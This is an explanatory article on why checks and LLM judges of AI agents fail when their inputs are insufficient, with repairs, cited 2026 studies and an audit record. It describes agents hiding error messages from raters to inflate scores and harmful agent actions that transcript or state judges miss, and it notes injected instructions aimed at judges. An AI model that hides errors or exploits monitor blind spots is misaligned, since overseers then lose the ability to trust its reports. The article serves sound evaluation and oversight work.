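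Suppose an agent installs software and succeeds 40% of the time. The rater sees only the log and believes that the chance of success is 90% if the log shows no errors and zero if it does. If the agent leaves error messages in the log, 40% of its logs are clean, and the rater's average estimate of success is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. If it suppresses the messages, every log is clean and the estimate is 90%. The agent is no better at the task, but it gets much better feedback for hiding the errors. The estimate would still be 90% if hiding them lowered the true success rate to 20%, as long as the rater's belief about clean logs stayed the same.

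Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, where an agent makes the outcome worse for the rater in order to show that its work is good. For example, it might produce long logs that the rater wouldn't want if they knew the work was fine. Under their assumptions, if this kind of training settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with the best behaviour.

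Developers who know what the raters saw, and what the raters believed about the rest, can sometimes correct for this and recover what the raters want. In other cases, different preferences lead to exactly the same feedback. For example, if nothing in the logs ever changes a rater's estimate of whether the agent deleted a backup, a rater who cares about backups will make the same choices as one who doesn't, and more ratings won't reveal which kind of rater the agent is working for.

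## What to do when the input falls short

If an agent's logs look the same whether or not it deleted a backup, more ratings of the logs won't help, but someone can look in the backup storage. That is the simplest of five repairs for a check with insufficient input:

| Repair | When it is right | Example for the report gate |
|---|---|---|
| Read the missing state directly | The deciding fact is in a known place | Open report.md and read the text under each heading |
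| Let the check look for evidence | The deciding fact is available, but in a different place each time | Let a judge search the folder for a report under any name |
| Add a check that separates the merged cases | Another input contains what this one omits | Use the tool log to see whether the agent opened the sources it cites |
| Return "insufficient evidence" | The evidence is missing in some cases only | The file exists but is damaged |
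| Narrow the claim | No affordable input would settle the property | Rename the verdict "file saved" |

It makes sense to try them in this order. A direct read takes few resources and is repeatable, while a judge that searches takes more and may search badly. An "insufficient evidence" verdict or a narrower claim stops people from relying on a pass that means less than they think, but it doesn't detect any more bad work.

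### Save the state before it changes

A check can read the state directly only if the state still exists when the check runs, or if someone saved it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested agents in software that changes while they use it. In one task, an agent books a clinic appointment and may take the nearest later slot that is free. A separate scoring program later tried to confirm the results of 78 early runs from the saved records. It confirmed all 32 failures, since one wrong detail proves a failure. It couldn't fully confirm any of the 46 successes, because the records didn't include every slot that was free at the time of booking, so a booking that skipped a nearer free slot could have left the same record as a correct one.

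Nobody could repair those records afterwards. In a later experiment, the researchers saved the appointment data, and the program's results matched the main evaluator's on all 51 runs, although the program still had to assume that each booking fitted the patient's calendar. A pass usually depends on more facts than a fail, so a team deciding what to save can start by listing everything a pass requires.

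### Judges that look for evidence

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that run their own checks before deciding. Such a judge might query a database, run a program or fetch a document, then use the result to reach a verdict or choose what to check next. Some follow a fixed rule, such as sending every maths problem to a solver. Others search only when their evidence seems weak. The most active ones run new tests on the work.

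*SCOUT* (2026), which looks for unsafe results after an agent has used a computer, combines several of these methods. Its judge has at most 20 turns, in which it can inspect files and settings with shell commands and Python, and operate the graphical interface. Clicking can change what the judge is supposed to inspect, so it is safer to run the judge on a copy.

How much does access to the state help? Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, kept the judge model and the definition of harm the same and changed only what the judge could read. One version read the agent's transcript. Another had read-only tools for inspecting the environment and never saw the transcript. The table shows the share of confirmed harms each one caught:

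| Environment | Harms | Transcript judge | State judge | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and shell commands | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Web browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| OS-Harm, a benchmark of general computer use | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |

The two judges missed different harms. The transcript judge missed a browser run in which the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's, because the transcript recorded only a write. The state judge missed runs in which the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. It also missed a deletion because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. It would have needed a copy of the earlier state to catch the deletion.

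These figures cover only runs on which both judges gave a verdict, 49 of 75 in the browser. Combining the judges also increases false alarms. On 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the transcript judge raised 6 and the state judge 14, so flagging a run whenever either one objects would raise between 14 and 20. On OS-Harm, combining them would catch 10 percentage points more of the harms but raise the false-alarm rate from 7% to between 16% and 23%.

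In Setia and colleagues' tests, the second input helped more when a separate judge read it. A single judge given both the transcript and the state missed more harms than one that read only the state. On the 150 OS-Harm runs, the judge with both inputs made about half as many tool calls (12.6 per run against 24.1), perhaps because the transcript already seemed to contain the answer.

The state judge cost about 51 cents and took 90 seconds per OS-Harm run with GPT-4.1, compared with under 4 cents and 148 seconds with a DeepSeek model. Checking 100,000 runs with GPT-4.1 would cost about $50,000. Setia and colleagues suggest running the judge once on a wide set of tasks to find the kinds of harm that existing rules miss, then writing cheap fixed rules for those. They don't propose using it as a live monitor.

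### New faults in these judges

A judge that finds the right evidence may still give the wrong verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges the agent's transcript and tools for inspecting its work. They then repeated the test with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite of the judge's first verdict. Depending on the judge and the task, this false claim overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts.

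In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the run anyway because of the expert's supposed opinion. In most of the wrong reversals by the two Claude judges (67% and 75%), the judge likewise investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts slightly more often in runs where they took more turns, so more investigation didn't protect them. This doesn't show that investigating does harm, because harder cases may take more turns. The simplest precaution is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt. A team that wants to pass on a reviewer's suspicion can ask the judge to check for a problem instead of asserting that there is one. In a related test, requests to check affected the judge much less than assertions did. The other remedies Brown and colleagues tried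 reduced the harmful reversals but also prevented some helpful corrections.

Judges can also cite evidence that doesn't exist. *EIO-Agents* (2026) describes a system for recording evaluations, including one in which a panel of LLM judges assessed a healthcare agent. The system marked 77 of the panel's decisions as invalid, 70 of them because the only evidence was a quotation that appeared in no source. A simple text search can catch this, and it is needed even when the judges agree.

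Tools don't reliably improve a judge on ordinary benchmarks. In their survey, You et al. compared judges on RM-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. One judge that used tools scored 83.7%, but the other four systems in the survey's agentic group scored 50% to 67%, below three reasoning models without tools (70% to 74%). The systems used different underlying models, so these scores don't isolate the effect of tools. RM-Bench puts both answers in the prompt, so it can't show how well a judge finds a database record missing from its input. You et al. also warn that search results or files can contain instructions aimed at the judge, so its tools need narrow permissions.

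### Whether the answer came from permitted evidence

Checking some properties requires a record of what the agent looked at. For example, an assistant may answer an employee's question correctly but use a file the employee has no right to see. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks for this without using a language model as a judge. A person reviews a contract that specifies which records the agent must consult, which it may use, and the latest date they may come from. Software then compares the agent's recorded searches and document requests with the contract, and its final answer with the known facts.

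In one test, the agent had to find out whether a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared on 2 March. It replied that there was no such page and cited other documents. The page existed and was one of eleven records in the contract's search area, but the agent never opened it. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the search 0.273, which were weighted 30% and 70% respectively for a combined score of 0.191. Two LLM judges scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85, and one praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date".

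The LLM judges had only the question and the agent's response, so this case shows the value of better input more than the value of fixed rules. A judge with access to the wiki might have found the page, but Flynt didn't test one.

Checking only the answers would also have rewarded guessing. On 39 questions about whether something had happened, the agent's average answer score was 0.487 without access to the records and 0.359 with access. Access didn't ensure a good search, and guesses on yes-or-no questions are often right.

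GroundEval records only the tool calls its software can observe, so it misses a document that someone pasted into the agent's prompt. Its verdicts also depend on the contract. In another test, the contract implied that an HR employee couldn't have known about a design discussion because the employee's role gave no access to meeting transcripts. A rule like that would be wrong about anyone who had heard the discussion in person.

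### Test each part of the repaired check

A repaired check often has several parts, and a good result for one part can look like a good result for the whole. Kadu and colleagues' 28-case test of their own evaluator is easy to misread in this way. GPT-6 built the cases from records of real runs. It left 10 valid and corrupted the other 18, for instance by moving the time of an event. It also wrote down in advance what each part of the evaluator should conclude:

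| Part of the evaluator | What it judges | Expected results matched |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer | Whether the booking and the agent's report are right | 28 of 28 |
| Validity check | Whether the run followed the test's rules, judged from raw logs | 24 of 28 |
| Replay of the saved evaluation | The outcome and validity, mostly using saved conclusions | 10 of 28 |

The outcome scorer could get a perfect result without rejecting all 18 corrupted records. If someone changes the time of an event but the booking is still right, the scorer should mark the outcome correct, and the validity check has to catch the change. The replay matched expectations on the 10 valid cases but rejected none of the corrupted ones. It recomputed some facts from the logs but kept the saved conclusions about whether the run was valid and the outcome correct. The corruptions had not changed those conclusions, so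 the replay could not detect the problem.

GPT-6 could read the evaluator's code when it built these cases. For another test, a GPT-6 chat that had seen only the rules and the record format designed 26 corruptions. The full evaluator caught 24 and gave no verdict on the other 2, while the outcome scorer alone caught 10. A Gemini agent then designed and built a third set with 39 corruptions. The evaluator caught 25 of these and accepted 12 as clean. It also rejected 3 of 16 valid records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts, but the result still suggests 24 out of 26 was too favourable an estimate.

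### When the evidence stays missing

If one of Kadu and colleagues' checks on a new test can't assess a requirement, it returns "monitor error", which blocks the test from use. But a benchmark usually has to give a score even when evidence is missing.

*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building web applications and uses an LLM judge to score each criterion. The judge must support every verdict with a record, such as a screenshot or a log of its actions in the browser, and a program checks that the record exists and is of a permitted type. If the record fails this check, the judge gets up to three more rounds to collect evidence. A criterion that still lacks valid evidence scores zero, but the others keep their scores.

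An application counts as successful only if it meets every mandatory criterion, so a zero for one missing record can fail the whole application. This rule seems reasonable when someone must show that an application works before releasing it. It is less suitable for estimating how many applications work, because a fault in the judge's browser may look like a fault in the application. Qiao and colleagues reduce this risk by rerunning evaluations that fail for technical reasons.

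### How a score becomes a range

Reporting undecided cases separately avoids counting them as passes or failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 other runs.

They found that the agent had really failed in 122 of the 150 runs. In 16, it had succeeded but the benchmark had rejected its work. Another 7 involved broken tasks, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The remaining 5 runs (3.3%) stayed undecided because there wasn't enough saved evidence.

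The benchmarks' verdicts were therefore wrong in at least 16 + 7 = 23 runs, or 15.3%. If all 5 undecided verdicts were wrong too, the total would be 28, or 18.7%. The same calculation gives a range for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Undecided | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 10 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 2 | 13.0% to 21.7% |
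| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0% to 4.2% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% to 30.4% |
| All | 150 | 23 | 5 | 15.3% to 18.7% |

Counting only the confirmed errors, VisualWebArena's verdicts look more reliable than OSWorld's, but the two undecided runs could reverse that order.

This range is separate from sampling error. Dong and colleagues give the 15.3% a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, because another sample of runs would have given a somewhat different figure. Auditing more runs would narrow that interval, but only better records would reduce the share of undecided cases.

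Leaving out the undecided runs gives 23 out of 145, or 15.9%. This is harmless here, but it can be misleading when the party being scored controls the evidence. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops work for AI shopping agents, warns that scoring only the readable pages rewards a shop for hiding the rest. Suppose one shop provides evidence for all ten tests and passes five, while another provides evidence for only two and passes one. Both score 50% on the readable tests, but the second shop's score on all ten could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

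*Get In, Decide, Prove* reports the observed score together with worst-case bounds and the share of tests that have evidence. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate AI output with linked evidence, keeps "unassessable" separate from "unsupported" but counts every claim in the denominator of its main score, so hiding evidence can't raise the score. For a release decision, it is usually prudent to use the bound that guards against the more harmful mistake.

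### Claims and records that fit the question

Sometimes the best fix is to narrow the claim. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) recommends that reviewers classify the evidence for each important claim, with "indeterminate" as one option, and state the narrowest claim the evidence supports. For example, one confirmed severe failure can be reason enough to fix a product, but it may not show how often the product fails. Dong and colleagues examined only failed runs, so their audit supports a claim about runs that were wrongly failed, but not about runs that were wrongly passed.

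It also helps to decide what people will need to know before designing a record. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes that a record can answer a yes-or-no question about specific events only if some procedure can recover the right answer from its contents in every case the question covers. This is the idea of a sufficient input, applied to the oversight of AI agents. Janssen gives four questions that an ordinary log of permitted actions can't answer:

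| Question | What the log shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | An agent sent something | Whether the content was protected and the recipient was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action ran | Who had the authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a confidential file and another sent a message | Whether the message contained information from the file |
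| Was delegated authority valid when an agent used it? | The agent used it | Whether it was still in force and covered that action |

Protecting the log against tampering doesn't add the missing facts. Janssen also points out that a record can have all the right fields and still be false or incomplete. The report describes a plan to test the proposal with three expert panels, each given a different type of record, but it has no results yet. If the panel with plain logs answered the questions about relations between events as well as the panel with the full records, the proposal would be wrong or trivial for that setting.

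*DEMM-Bench* (2026) uses labels that help teams choose a repair. "Partial" means the record contains relevant evidence, but in separate pieces or without a necessary link, so someone may be able to connect it. "Structurally unfillable" means the record has no place for the required fact, so the team has to change what it records. Other labels cover conflicting evidence and records that may contain a decision but don't expose the evidence for it.

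*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a program that scores how well a record fills twelve fields needed to reconstruct a decision. The program can also return "insufficient evidence". Four sets of records scored between 0.458 and 0.833. In an artificial example of a release gate, a record that scored 0.542 failed, and a version with better logging scored 0.667 and passed.

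A total like this helps find poor records, but it can't establish that a record is sufficient for a particular question. A record with eleven good fields and no information about permissions can't show whether an agent had permission. Solozobov also recommends reporting a separate score for each property, and these scores matter more than the total for judging sufficiency.

### A completed audit record

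The record below is for the gate that checks for report.md, in the version where 10 of the 40 incomplete runs crash before saving a file. It assumes each run starts in an empty folder, because otherwise a report from an earlier run could pass the check.

| Item | Original gate | Repaired gate |
|---|---|---|
| Property | All twelve required parts of the report have text | The same |
| Fields read | Whether report.md exists | The full text of report.md and the list of required parts |
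| Writer of each field | The agent creates the file, and the file system reports that it exists | The agent writes the text, and the task's author writes the list in a place the agent can't edit |
| Indistinguishable pair | A complete report and one that stops at part nine, both saved as report.md | None for this property, if the gate reads the whole file after the agent has stopped |
| Planted failures | Rejects a missing file; passes an empty file and a report with one blank part | Rejects all three |
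| Known good case | Passes a complete report | Passes a complete report |
| Result on 100 runs, 60 of them complete | Passes 90, including 30 incomplete | Passes 60, all complete |
| Missing evidence | Has no separate verdict | Returns "insufficient evidence" and blocks the run if the file is damaged or too long to read in full |
| Repair | Keep it as a crash detector named "file saved" | Count the words under each required heading |
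| Remaining claim | "A file named report.md exists" | "All twelve parts contain text", which doesn't mean that the text is relevant or the figures are right |
| Repeat the audit when | The agent's way of saving files changes | The list of parts, the file format or the gate's reading limit changes |
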